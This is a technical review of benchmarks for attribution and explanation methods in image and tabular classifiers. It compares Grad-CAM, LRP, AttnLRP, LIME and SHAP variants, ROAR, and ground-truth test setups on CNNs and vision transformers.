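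Other measures gave LRP opposite ranks on the same task. It came first on monotonicity correlation, which compares the scores with how much the prediction varies when parts change. It came last on faithfulness estimate, which compares the scores with drops in the prediction across many images. Its average rank of 12.0 doesn't show either result. The ranks for DeiT on ImageNet are harder to assess because the detailed scores published for that task are identical to those for EfficientNet on the retinal scans, apparently because of a copying error.

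Guo and colleagues argue that one ideal attribution would be best on all ten measures, but they assume that a single set of scores can have the best possible correlation for every choice of removed parts. No such scores exist when parts duplicate each other. Suppose an applicant's income and tax bill carry the same information, so removing either one leaves the prediction unchanged but removing both lowers it by 0.5. Removing debt lowers it by 0.2, whether or not income is also removed. Debt must score higher than the tax bill, because removing debt alone has more effect. But income and tax together must score higher than income and debt together, so the tax bill must score higher than debt. Any actual attribution fails one of these comparisons, so which method looks best will depend on which subsets the test removes.

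### The explainer trained for the test

DeepFaith, a network that Guo and colleagues trained to produce explanations in a single forward pass, had the best average rank on each of the twelve tasks, tying on two. It took 0.6 to 3.1 milliseconds per image. However, they optimized it for the measures they later used to rank it. They first collected explanations from the existing methods and discarded those that scored badly on any of the ten measures. They then trained the network to imitate the rest and to increase the correlation between its scores and the drops in the prediction, which is what faithfulness correlation estimates.

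DeepFaith's first place is weak evidence that it explains models well, because it was trained towards the kind of measure used in these tests and the other methods weren't built to do well on them. Training towards a sensible measure is legitimate, and DeepFaith may well be a good explainer. On the wholesale table, it ranked first overall with an average rank of 1.8, despite having the worst deletion score of all nine methods, 0.551.

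The published time also excludes preparation. For DeiT on ImageNet, the researchers generated explanations of 20,000 images with 14 methods. At the published speeds, this would take about 24 hours, most of it for Score-CAM, before any scoring or training. As with FastSHAP, this preparation is worthwhile only for someone with very many predictions to explain.

### The LATEC benchmark

The disagreement between measures was already well documented. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) presented the LATEC benchmark, which covers 17 explanation methods and 20 measures, 11 of them for faithfulness, on images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds (objects stored as sets of points in space).

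Each method was tested for whether the measures agreed on its rank better than random rankings would. They did in only about 27% of cases for DeepLIFT and Score-CAM, but in a large majority for KernelSHAP, Deep SHAP and Gradient SHAP.

Measures can disagree because one of them works much like the method it scores. Occlusion, which slides a blank square over the image and records the drop in the prediction, ranked 3rd of 17 on region perturbation and 15th on deletion. In LATEC, region perturbation removes square patches, much as occlusion does, while deletion removes 50 pixels at a time. In the DeepFaith study the two measures were practically identical, so the size of the removed pieces can matter more than the name of the test. Averaging more measures doesn't fix this if they share a mechanism. Klein and colleagues recommend using a varied set of measures and reporting both the average and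 the spread of each method's ranks.

The two studies reach nearly opposite conclusions about LRP, although they used the same image networks and the same values for LRP's ε and γ. For convolutional networks on images, LATEC ranked 14 methods by faithfulness as follows, with ties sharing a rank.

| Method | LATEC rank, of 14 | DeepFaith study's average rank, of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient SHAP | 1 | 6.4–9.5 |
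| Deep SHAP | 2 | 5.6–9.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 6.6–8.2 |
| LRP | 11.5 | 4.5–5.4 |
| KernelSHAP | 13 | 5.9–12.1 |
| LIME | 14 | 6.6–9.9 |

The columns aren't on the same scale, because the first is a final rank and the second an average over measures, but that can't explain such a large change in LRP's position. Klein and colleagues attribute LRP's low rank to the way it concentrates relevance on very few pixels and misses other important ones. Guo and colleagues compared patches instead, and combining pixel scores into patches may have removed this weakness. If so, LRP is better at finding the right region than at ranking the pixels in it.

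LIME and KernelSHAP came last in LATEC, and Klein and colleagues advise against both for images. But they too allowed only ten altered images for a grid of 196 patches. For images, they fitted the formulas with the lasso, which with ten samples can give non-zero scores to at most ten patches. At least 186 patches then tie at zero, and the deletion test removes them in an arbitrary order. These ties are a good reason not to use ten samples, but the ranking isn't evidence against LIME with 1,000.

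But a small budget didn't always lead to a low rank. On point clouds, LIME ranked among the top three for faithfulness with ten samples for 1,024 points. Ten samples are too few to measure each point's effect, so a high rank on these tests doesn't guarantee that the scores are right.

### Removing pixels and retraining

All these tests feed the network images with parts removed, a kind of image it never saw in training. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much this matters in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. Then they trained new networks on photographs altered the same way. These reached 63.5%, so most of the information needed to classify the photographs was still there. The original network failed mainly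 because it hadn't been trained on such images.

They proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels, for example the top 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the attribution.

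When the researchers retrained the model after removing pixels, plain gradients and integrated gradients did no better than choosing pixels at random, and often did worse. Both methods had seemed to work when the researchers removed pixels without retraining.

ROAR takes far more computing than the other tests. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 networks. A hospital that wants to check the heatmaps of one classifier is unlikely to do this.

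It also measures something different, because a new network may use information that the original ignored, or manage without pixels that the original needed. Hooker and colleagues illustrate ROAR with a table of 16 columns, of which only four carry information about the label. They removed the other 12 first, following the worst possible ranking. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which they regard as a false signal, but with retraining it held until they began removing the informative columns.

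But all 16 columns in that example share the same noise, and a linear model can use the 12 to cancel the noise in the other four. The original model did rely on the 12, so the early fall in accuracy partly reflected how that model worked. ROAR is the better test of which columns contain information about the label, but its result can mislead when used to check an explanation of a particular bank's model.

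### Smooth heatmaps have an advantage

ROAR also favours some shapes of heatmap. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared removing scattered pixels with removing a single rectangle, neither of which uses any information about the model. They then trained networks to recognise bird species from what was left.

| Share of pixels removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
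|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A network can fill in scattered gaps from neighbouring pixels, but a rectangle may hide the whole bird. The random rectangle therefore scores much better on ROAR than the random pixels, although neither explains the network's predictions.

They next blurred the heatmaps of real methods. Blurring uses only the heatmap, so it can't add information about the model. It still improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the score on ROAD, a later variant intended to reduce ROAR's biases, in 78 of 81. A simple measure of heatmap roughness accounted for 82% to 95% of the differences in ROAR accuracy between methods.

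Blurring had no clear effect on Grad-CAM, whose maps are already smooth, so Grad-CAM starts with an advantage over LRP and Deep SHAP in any such comparison. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a likely example. In its ROAR test on small photographs, when Deep SHAP chose which pixels to remove, accuracy didn't fall until 70% were gone. It fell earlier when Grad-CAM chose them. The researchers suspected that smoothness had helped Grad-CAM, so they smoothed the maps from their own method, and its results became similar to Grad-CAM's.

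Song and colleagues advise reporting the smoothness of the maps alongside the ROAR scores, but they don't recommend abandoning ROAR. A useful control for a test on one's own classifier is a Grad-CAM map from a different image, which is as smooth as the real map but contains no information about the image being tested. If removing the pixels it highlights lowers the prediction as much as removing those the real map highlights, the test hasn't shown that the real map is faithful.

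## Vision transformers: where Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation need changing

In Guo and colleagues' tests, LRP ranked well on convolutional networks but near the bottom on DeiT, a vision transformer. LIME and KernelSHAP can run on a transformer unchanged, but Grad-CAM and LRP need adapting first, and their scores depend on how they are adapted.

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 attribution methods across eight networks, using the same 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with outlined objects. ResNet-50 is convolutional, ViT-B/16 is the standard vision transformer, and the other six networks are later designs that use attention in different ways. Grad-CAM, LIME and Gradient SHAP ran on all eight networks, but AttnLRP, a version of LRP made for transformers, ran only on ViT-B/16.

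### Tokens, attention and the class token

ViT-B/16 cuts a 224 by 224 image into 196 patches and turns each patch into a token, a list of 768 numbers. It also adds a class token, which doesn't belong to any patch. Twelve blocks then update all 197 tokens, and the classifier uses only the final class token.

Each block updates the tokens by attention. For a given token, the network calculates a score for every token in the image, and softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The token then receives a weighted sum of all the tokens' "values", which are numbers computed from their contents. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights. A small fully connected network then processes each token separately.

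### Rebuilding a grid for Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM needs feature maps, but a vision transformer produces tokens instead. The usual solution is to drop the class token and arrange the patch tokens in a grid that matches the image. In a model with 196 patch tokens of 768 numbers each, the grid is 14 × 14, and each of the 768 positions gives one feature map. For example, if an image has four patches with tokens (4, 0), (0, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 2), the first numbers form a 2 × 2 map with a 4 at top left, and the second numbers form a map with a 2 at bottom right. Grad-CAM can then weight and add these maps as it does in a convolutional network.

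The user still has to decide which activations to use. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists six places to read them within each block, including the tokens before attention, the attention weights themselves and the block's final output. A map made from tokens shows which patches' contents supported the class, while one made from attention weights shows which connections between tokens supported it.

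Adapting Grad-CAM also requires choosing which gradients to use. The original method averages them over all positions, which here are the patch tokens. Some adaptations use only the class token's gradient, because the classifier reads that token. With 12 blocks, six places in each block and two kinds of gradient, ViT-B/16 has 144 possible Grad-CAM maps for one image and one class.

Maps made from attention heads also depend on whether the program removes negative values before or after adding the heads' scores. If one head gives a patch a score of 2 and another gives it −2, the total is 2 if the program removes negatives first and 0 if it adds first.

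Grad-CAM produces a blank heatmap when it uses the patch tokens leaving the last block of a vision transformer that classifies from the class token alone. Changing those patch tokens has no effect on the class score, so their gradients are zero. Grad-CAM averages these gradients to weight each map, so every weight is also zero. Nishankar and colleagues avoided this by using the tokens that enter the last block, after a step that rescales them. Those tokens can still influence the class token through the last round of attention.

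Wall and colleagues made many of the possible maps for a single photograph of a terrier. Some highlighted the dog and others its surroundings, and a few looked almost inverted. Maps from the middle blocks often looked more convincing than those from the last block, but a user who picks the most convincing map may not get the most faithful one.

### How 175 papers described their Grad-CAM maps

Wall and colleagues also read 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a closely related technique to vision transformers and checked what each paper cited to support its method.

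| What the paper cited or explained | Papers |
|---|---|
| Only the original Grad-CAM or other methods for convolutional networks | 101 |
| A justification for transformers, or an earlier adaptation that it used | 26 |
| An earlier adaptation, without saying that it used it | 18 |
| Only the software library pytorch-grad-cam | 17 |
| Nothing about Grad-CAM | 13 |

Most of the papers don't describe their method in enough detail to reproduce the heatmaps. The 26 papers in the second row used 13 different adaptations between them, so even the careful papers don't share a standard method. Readers of the 17 that cite the library can at least find code. Nishankar and colleagues followed the library's usual recipe for a vision transformer.

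The search covered only CVF Open Access, the NeurIPS proceedings and IEEE Access. A missing citation doesn't make a heatmap wrong. In 135 of the papers, Grad-CAM only illustrated the results. The missing citation matters more in the other 40, which used the maps as part of a larger system or for measurements.

The same method can give different results in different software. Nishankar and colleagues measured how much each heatmap changed after they slightly altered the image. For Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16, the average change was 1.94 with pytorch-grad-cam and 0.27 when they reran the test on 100 images with their own code. They attribute the difference to the software and the exact layer.

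Grad-CAM++ has a more serious problem. This variant did better than plain Grad-CAM on the lymph-node images, where the networks were convolutional, but on ViT-B/16 its average change was 17.18, and its brightest point fell on the object less often than a random point would. Grad-CAM++ calculates its weights by dividing by a quantity that can come close to zero when every token can influence every other. In the rerun, it produced blank maps for 12 of 100 images on ViT-B/16 and 78 of 100 on MaxViT-S, which also has attention across the whole image. On Swin-B, where attention stays within small windows, it was as stable as plain Grad-CAM.

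### Passing relevance back through attention

LRP's ordinary rules divide a neuron's relevance among inputs that have fixed weights. In attention, the weights are activations calculated from the image. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) adds rules for this case.

Suppose a token attends to two patches with attention scores of 1.1 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the patches' values are 4 and 8, the output is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 3 + 2 = 5. If the output has a relevance of 5, the ordinary rule for a sum gives 3 to the first product and 2 to the second.

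AttnLRP then splits each product's relevance equally between its attention weight and its value. Multiplying each factor by its gradient would instead give the full 3 to both factors of the first product, which counts it twice. The equal split is also the Shapley value when the reference is zero, because neither factor contributes anything without the other. The two weights therefore get 1.5 and 1, and so do the two values.

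The relevance of the weights continues back through softmax to the attention scores. If xᵢ is a score, sᵢ is its softmax weight and Rᵢ is the relevance of that weight, the score's relevance is

xᵢ × (Rᵢ − sᵢ × Σⱼ Rⱼ).

The first score gets a relevance of 1.1 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 2.5) = −0.41. This is negative because raising the first patch's score would take attention away from the second patch, which has the larger value. The second score is 0, so its relevance is also 0.

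Of the 2.5 that reached the weights, −0.41 goes to the scores and the other 2.91 goes to a hidden bias. The bias makes sense because softmax doesn't return zero when its inputs are zero. If both scores were 0, each patch would still have a weight of 0.5 and the output would be 6, so most of the output doesn't depend on the scores.

Transformers also subtract each token's mean and divide by its standard deviation. A linear approximation of this step at the actual input would assign almost all the relevance to a bias term, so AttnLRP passes relevance through the division unchanged.

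*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier method that treats the attention weights as constants. In the example, the two values would get the full 3 and 2, and the scores would get nothing. This method is simpler, but it can't show that a prediction depended on the attention weights.

Achtibat and colleagues compared both methods on ViT-B/16. They removed parts of ImageNet photographs from most to least relevant and in the reverse order, then measured the area between the two prediction curves, where a larger area is better.

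| Method | Area between the curves |
|---|---|
| AttnLRP, γ rule in linear layers | 6.19 |
| Constant attention weights, γ rule | 6.06 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 |
| Constant attention weights, ε rule | 2.53 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 |
| Gradient × input | 0.80 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.27 |
| Random scores | 0.01 |

Switching the linear layers from the ε rule to the γ rule more than doubled the older method's score, while AttnLRP's treatment of softmax added only 0.13. The γ rule matters so much because gradients in vision transformers are noisy, which produces noisy heatmaps, according to LXT's *Quickstart for the Mathematical Explicit Version*, a guide to the AttnLRP software. γ needs tuning for each model.

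These results come from AttnLRP's developers, who had a reason to configure it well. KernelSHAP's score of 4.71 is encouraging for users who don't want to adapt a method to vision transformers, although KernelSHAP needs many more forward passes.

AttnLRP may still lose some relevance. Transformers add a positional encoding to each token to record where its patch was in the image. *Revisiting LRP*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, points out that earlier LRP methods for transformers ignore this encoding, so their scores don't account for the whole output.

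### Why AttnLRP ran on one network of eight

Nishankar and colleagues had no attention-specific LRP rules for six of their transformers. Swin-B, for example, limits attention to windows, and the two EfficientViT networks replace softmax attention with a cheaper linear formula. The AttnLRP software could have applied generic rules to these six models, but the researchers left those results out because a poor score might have reflected the wrong rules rather than a weakness of the method. ResNet-50 has no attention, so it would need ordinary LRP.

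They also tried ordinary LRP, using Captum, a general PyTorch library of attribution methods. It couldn't run on any of the networks, including ResNet-50, because each contained a type of layer it didn't support. This was a limitation of the software, since LRP was designed for networks like ResNet-50 and other studies have run it on that model.

Guo and colleagues nevertheless reported LRP results for DeiT. The two studies don't contradict each other, because other software can send relevance through layers that Captum rejects, though it may use unsuitable rules even when it runs without an error. Guo and colleagues' settings for ε and γ don't determine how relevance passes through softmax or the attention products, so LRP's low ranks on DeiT don't show how AttnLRP would perform.

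Several libraries now offer more than Captum:

- LXT contains AttnLRP for vision transformers and language models. It leaves the forward pass unchanged and replaces the usual gradients with LRP rules in the backward pass.
- Zennit lets users assign a rule to each type of layer, but every part of the model, including the activation functions, has to be a standard PyTorch module. A user on GitHub described getting an error when applying one of its ready-made sets of rules to ViT-B/16, which has layer types without an existing rule.
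- The program in *Always Keep Your Promises*, which works through elementary operations instead of layers, could help with unusual kinds of attention, but Nishankar and colleagues didn't test it.

LRP is also patented. According to LXT's licence notes, it is free only for personal and scientific use, so a company would have to check the terms before using it in a product.

### Localisation on the eight networks

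Nishankar and colleagues used two localisation tests. Their pointing game uses a rectangle drawn around the object, which covers 59% of the image on average, and a random point scored 0.61. The stricter test measures the share of the heatmap's total value inside the object's exact outline. A random map would score 0.18 on this test.

| Network | How it combines information across the image | Grad-CAM, pointing game | Grad-CAM, share inside outline | Gradient SHAP, pointing game | LIME, pointing game |
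|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolution | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| ViT-B/16 | Attention among all patches | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Swin-B | Attention within shifting windows | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| PVT-v2-B2 | Attention to a reduced grid | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| MaxViT-S | Attention within blocks and across a sparse grid | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| MobileViT-v2 | Convolution and attention | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
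| EfficientViT-B1 | Linear attention | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | Linear attention | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

AttnLRP scored 0.83 in the pointing game on ViT-B/16, lower than Grad-CAM and LIME but well above Gradient SHAP. The method's description mentions the ε rule for linear layers, so this may have been the noisier version of AttnLRP. The outline test covered only Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and four gradient methods.

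The pointing game checks only a map's brightest point, so a map can score perfectly even when much of its value lies off the object. On Swin-B, Grad-CAM's brightest point was always inside the rectangle, but only about half of the map's total value lay on the object. By the stricter test, which measures that share, the gradient method VarGrad matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks.

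Grad-CAM does badly on EfficientViT-B2 in both tests. The network has a 7 by 7 grid of features, so a missing grid isn't the cause. Nishankar and colleagues suggest that linear attention spreads information across the whole image and makes the grid too uniform. On 20 images, the features varied about half as much between cells as in Swin-B. Their explanation can only be partial, because ViT-B/16 and MaxViT-S also spread information across the whole image, and Grad-CAM worked well on both.

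The pointing-game scores may be less precise than 1,000 images would suggest. For the last five networks in the table, 53 of the 55 published scores across all methods are multiples of 0.02. Scores from 50 images always are, whereas only about half of the scores from 1,000 images would be after rounding to two decimals. With 50 images, a score near 0.55 has a standard error of about 0.07, so that score wouldn't be clearly below the random score of 0.61. The outline scores explicitly cover 1,000 images, so they are better evidence that Grad-CAM localises poorly on EfficientViT-B2.

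Nishankar and colleagues also found that the methods' ranking by pointing-game score changed between networks. Across all pairs of networks, the average rank correlation was 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.48), and between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 it was only 0.17. A method that localises well on a ResNet may therefore be a poor choice for a transformer.

### Fast methods and an inconclusive faithfulness test

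Grad-CAM took an average of 26.5 milliseconds per image across all eight networks, compared with 32.7 for Gradient SHAP and 1,488 for LIME. AttnLRP took 57.4 milliseconds on ViT-B/16. Small differences among the fast methods mean little, because SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients for several noisy copies of an image, took 20.9 milliseconds, while a single plain gradient took 31.9.

Nishankar and colleagues plot these times under the caption "Cost buys no fidelity", but the vertical axis is the average pointing-game score. The plot shows that slower methods didn't localise objects better, and doesn't measure how faithfully they described the networks.

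The study's main faithfulness measure did not distinguish between the methods. Their average faithfulness correlations ranged from −0.072 to 0.085, with no statistical evidence of a difference (p = 0.57). Scores for single images had a standard deviation of 0.22 to 0.25, which is larger than any difference between the averages.

The methods may still differ in faithfulness. The test changed only 224 features at a time, less than half a percent of the image, and repeated this 20 times per image. Changes that small would often barely affect the prediction, leaving little variation for the scores to correlate with.

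The researchers also converted negative scores to positive ones before testing, so a patch that counted strongly against the class looked the same as one that counted strongly for it. This can worsen the results for LIME, Gradient SHAP and AttnLRP, but not for Grad-CAM, which has already removed negative values.

A second measure, the faithfulness estimate, varied more but was also inconclusive. Grad-CAM scored 0.229 on ResNet-50, 0.013 on ViT-B/16 and −0.093 on MaxViT-S. After correction for testing five measures, the differences between methods were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055).

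### Attention rollout and a test on silicon wafers

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (May 2026) reached a much less favourable result for Grad-CAM. Jia, Zhao and Li trained networks to recognise defect patterns on silicon wafers from 64 by 64 pixel images. One was ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer with 12 blocks. They compared Grad-CAM on this network with attention rollout, which uses only the attention weights.

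Rollout follows information from the patches to the class token through all the blocks. In each block, it averages the attention weights over the heads and assumes that a token keeps half of its old content and takes the other half from the tokens it attends to. If A is the table of averaged weights for a block, I is the table that links each token only to itself, and R is the running result, the update is

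R(new) = ½ (A + I) × R(old).

Suppose patch P attends only to patch Q in the first block, and the class token attends only to P in the second. After the first block, P consists of half P and half Q. After the second, the class token consists of half its own content and half P's, so a quarter comes from each patch. Q therefore gets a score even though the class token never attended to it directly.

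Rollout needs no gradients, but it can't distinguish between classes. If a photograph contains a dog and a cat, the map is the same whichever animal the user asks about. Mehri (2024), in *SkipPLUS*, found that the original forms of methods of this general type work poorly on vision transformers, mainly because of how they combine the blocks. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, rollout scored 0.64 in the pointing game, barely above chance.

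On the wafers, however, rollout did far better than Grad-CAM. Jia and colleagues used a deletion test that set pixels to zero, in which a lower score is better. Rollout scored 0.221, Grad-CAM 0.492 and deletion in random order 0.480. The next table compares these results with those of the other two studies.

| Study and network | What Grad-CAM used | Test | Grad-CAM | Rollout | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
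| Nishankar and colleagues, ViT-B/16 | Tokens entering the last block | Pointing game, higher is better | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Achtibat and colleagues, ViT-B/16 | Attention weights in the last block | Area between removal curves, higher is better | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.01 |
| Jia and colleagues, ViT-Tiny | Last encoder layer | Deletion, lower is better | 0.492 | 0.221 | 0.480 |

These results can all be correct, because the studies tested three different versions of Grad-CAM and used different kinds of test. The pointing game measures localisation, while the other two tests in the table measure faithfulness. A map can have its brightest point on a large central object and still rank the rest of the image badly.

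The wafer result probably also has a simpler cause. Jia and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the last encoder layer, and their example map is blank, which they say is expected for a non-convolutional network. But Grad-CAM also produces a blank map when it uses patch tokens that the classifier ignores. If most of the maps were blank, all their pixels were tied and the program deleted them in an arbitrary order, so a score close to random is unsurprising. Using the tokens that enter the last block might have given a different result.

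Grad-CAM also did poorly on the convolutional networks in this study, so the transformer's design can't be the only reason it failed on these images. It scored 0.486 on a ResNet-18, where a random order scored 0.498, and 0.544 on a DenseNet-121, where a random order scored 0.508. The wafer images are small, and the heatmaps mostly highlighted one quadrant regardless of where the defect was.

Rollout's advantage also depended on the test. When Jia and colleagues blurred pixels instead of setting them to zero, rollout's score worsened from 0.221 to 0.693, behind Grad-CAM's 0.559 on the ResNet-18. Background pixels in a wafer image have the value zero, so zeroing a pixel removes a defect cleanly, while blurring can leave traces of it.

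They also tried RISE, a model-agnostic method that hides random parts of the image and gives high scores to parts that tend to be visible when the prediction is high. With 4,000 masked copies per image, RISE scored 0.093 on ViT-Tiny, much better than rollout, even though it uses only the network's predictions. Rollout's score still shows that the attention weights contained useful information about those predictions.

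The ranking changed again on photographs of manufactured objects. Rollout scored 0.770 on deletion, worse than RISE on the same transformer (0.656) and Grad-CAM on any of the other three networks. But rollout's maps overlapped with the outlines of the defects more than any others in the test. An inspector judging the maps by eye would probably have preferred rollout, even though deleting the pixels it ranked highest had comparatively little effect on the prediction.

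## Data and models built so that the right explanation is known

In Jia and colleagues' wafer tests, attention rollout looked good or bad depending on how they removed pixels. Neither result shows whether the heatmap was right, because nobody knew which pixels the network used. Experimenters can avoid this problem by building the data or the model themselves, so that they know which parts matter before they run an explanation method. They can then compare the method's scores with that known answer instead of with how the network's output changes when pixels are removed.

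### The right scores for "A and B"

Suppose someone writes a model by hand that outputs 1 if inputs A and B are both 1, and 0 otherwise. For a row where both are 1, we know exactly how the model reached its output, but several sets of scores for A and B could still be right.

| Question | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| How far does the output fall if this input alone becomes 0? | 1 | 1 |
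| How do A and B share the rise from an output of 0, if both start at 0? | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| How do they share the difference from the average over all four possible rows? | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| How steeply does the output change with this input? | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |

The middle two rows give Shapley values computed with different background data. The slope in the last row depends on how the programmer wrote the model. It is 1 if the model computes A + B − 1 and replaces negative results with zero, and 0 if it uses a threshold, although both versions give the same output for all four input rows.

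If A is 1 and B is 0, the output is 0. With a reference where both inputs are 0, both scores are 0 because the output hasn't changed. With a reference where both are 1, B gets −1 and A gets 0, which fits the everyday explanation that B was missing. A known-answer test therefore has to specify what the scores should measure as well as the model, and a method can fail the test by correctly measuring something else.

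### Networks written by hand

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small networks for tabular data, each with one awkward behaviour. Most have ten inputs. The table gives the average squared difference between each method's scores and the correct scores, so lower is better. "Sampled Shapley" adds the inputs one at a time in random orders and averages each input's effect across those orders.

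| Behaviour | LIME | KernelSHAP | Sampled Shapley | DeepLIFT | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| One input cancels another | 0.179 | 0.470 | 0.055 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| A category changes a column's weight | 0.099 | 0.128 | 0.073 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| A value of zero changes the output | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 11.899 |
| AND of ten inputs | 0.064 | 0.355 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.094 |
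| OR of ten inputs | 0.064 | 0.352 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 3.287 |

KernelSHAP's regression gives exact Shapley values for any model if it covers every coalition. Sampled Shapley estimates the same values and had a far smaller error on AND. Fitting a linear formula to a non-linear model therefore can't be the main reason KernelSHAP struggles, although Lee and colleagues suggest this explanation for both KernelSHAP and LIME.

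The query budget is a more likely cause. The researchers don't report it, but they used the Captum library, whose default for KernelSHAP is 25 altered rows, while ten inputs have 1,024 coalitions. KernelSHAP's error on AND was higher than the error of about 0.09 that would result from giving every input a score of zero.

Sampled Shapley did better than the other estimator but needs more model calls, about 250 for ten inputs at Captum's default of 25 orders. DeepLIFT needs only a few passes, yet it matched the right scores exactly on AND and OR.

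Some of the other errors come from how the right answer is defined. Suppose a salary adds 3 to an old client's credit score but would add only 1 to a young client's. XAI-Units defines the right answer for the old client as 3 for salary and 0 for age group. If the reference is a young client with no salary, the exact Shapley values are 2 for salary and 1 for age group, so they count as wrong, and more computation would not change that.

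The cancellation test has the same problem. A normal temperature might lower a patient's predicted risk by 2, unless the patient has just taken a drug that reduces fever. For a patient with both, XAI-Units lists −2 for the temperature and +2 for the drug as the correct attributions. The Shapley values are −1 and +1, and the gradient methods give 0 for both because the cancellation switches off the unit that carries the effect.

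Lee and colleagues exposed a software fault by writing a classifier in which some inputs add the same amount to every class's score, so they can't affect the probabilities. Captum's DeepLIFT gave these inputs large importance scores, with an average error of 62.9. The error fell to zero when the researchers explained the class scores before softmax and applied the normalisation step that DeepLIFT's inventors recommend. This fault would have been harder to find on real data, where a surprising importance score might be correct.

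The failures may not carry over to trained networks. DeepLIFT's error fell from 0.175 to 0.061 on a network trained to imitate the cancellation, perhaps because training spreads the cancellation over many units. KernelSHAP's error rose to 0.574 on the same network.

Training also makes the right explanation less certain. AND is true for only one of the 1,024 combinations of ten inputs, so a network that always answers "false" is wrong for only that combination. The trained network's tiny prediction error therefore doesn't show that it learned the rule, and scores that are right for the rule may be wrong for the network.

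### Bird silhouettes, their outlines and a three-column table

In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) instead derive the right explanation from the trained model. They start from FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-drawn birds with six parts, such as wings, tail and beak. A part's true importance is the drop in the prediction when the program redraws the bird without it. This is still a removal test, but the training data include birds with missing parts, so the altered pictures resemble ones the network was trained on.

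The researchers turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes and trained a ResNet50 to classify them. They then traced each silhouette and recorded the distance from its centre to each point on the outline, which gave a time series of up to 1,251 steps. For the table, they trained a small network on three columns.

The main measure, similarity, is the overlap between a method's scores and the true importances, where 1 is a perfect match.

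| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | Not run | 0.636 |
| Plain gradient | 0.378 | Not run | 0.980 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | Not run |
| T-SHAP, time windows | Not run | 0.424 | Not run |

KernelSHAP scored only 0.007 on time series. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that it failed because it treated every time step as a separate feature, and perhaps because its background set was small. T-SHAP, which computes Shapley values for whole stretches of the series, did about as well as LIME.

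A default setting in the SHAP library could explain the similarity score almost exactly. The researchers say they used KernelSHAP's default configuration for tables, and recent versions of the library keep only ten features by default. If the true importance is spread evenly over 1,251 steps, ten non-zero scores can overlap with it by at most 10/1,251, or 0.008. If this is the cause, changing that setting would raise the similarity, although the default sampling budget would still provide fewer than four coalitions per step.

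LIME's 0.442 is also hard to judge because the study doesn't include a control explanation that gives every step the same score. If the important steps make up 40% of a series and matter equally, that control would have a similarity of 0.4.

KernelSHAP had higher similarity than LIME on both silhouettes and the table, although it used 25 altered inputs and LIME used 1,500. LIME did better for silhouettes on a second measure, of whether relevant pixels rank above randomly chosen ones. It scored 0.932 and KernelSHAP 0.848, while DeepLIFT and the plain gradient stayed near the chance level of 0.5. The researchers attribute this to the superpixels, which separate the bird from the empty background. LIME therefore found the bird but often missed the part that mattered.

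Each column in the table runs from 0 to 1 in 100 steps, and its true importance is the change in the prediction when its value drops by one step. This is almost the definition of a gradient, so the gradient's near-perfect score is little evidence of its merit for other questions.

The network learned whether this sum exceeds 0.6:

0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2).

At x₁ = 1, the first curve is flat. Lowering x₁ by one step reduces the sum by only 0.00006, while lowering x₂ from 0.5 to 0.49 reduces it by 0.0028. By this test, x₂ is about 45 times as important as x₁. But setting x₁ to zero would reduce the sum by 0.5, and setting x₂ to zero would reduce it by only 0.18. LIME, KernelSHAP and DeepLIFT all used zero as the replacement value, so they were closer to measuring the effect of setting each input to zero.

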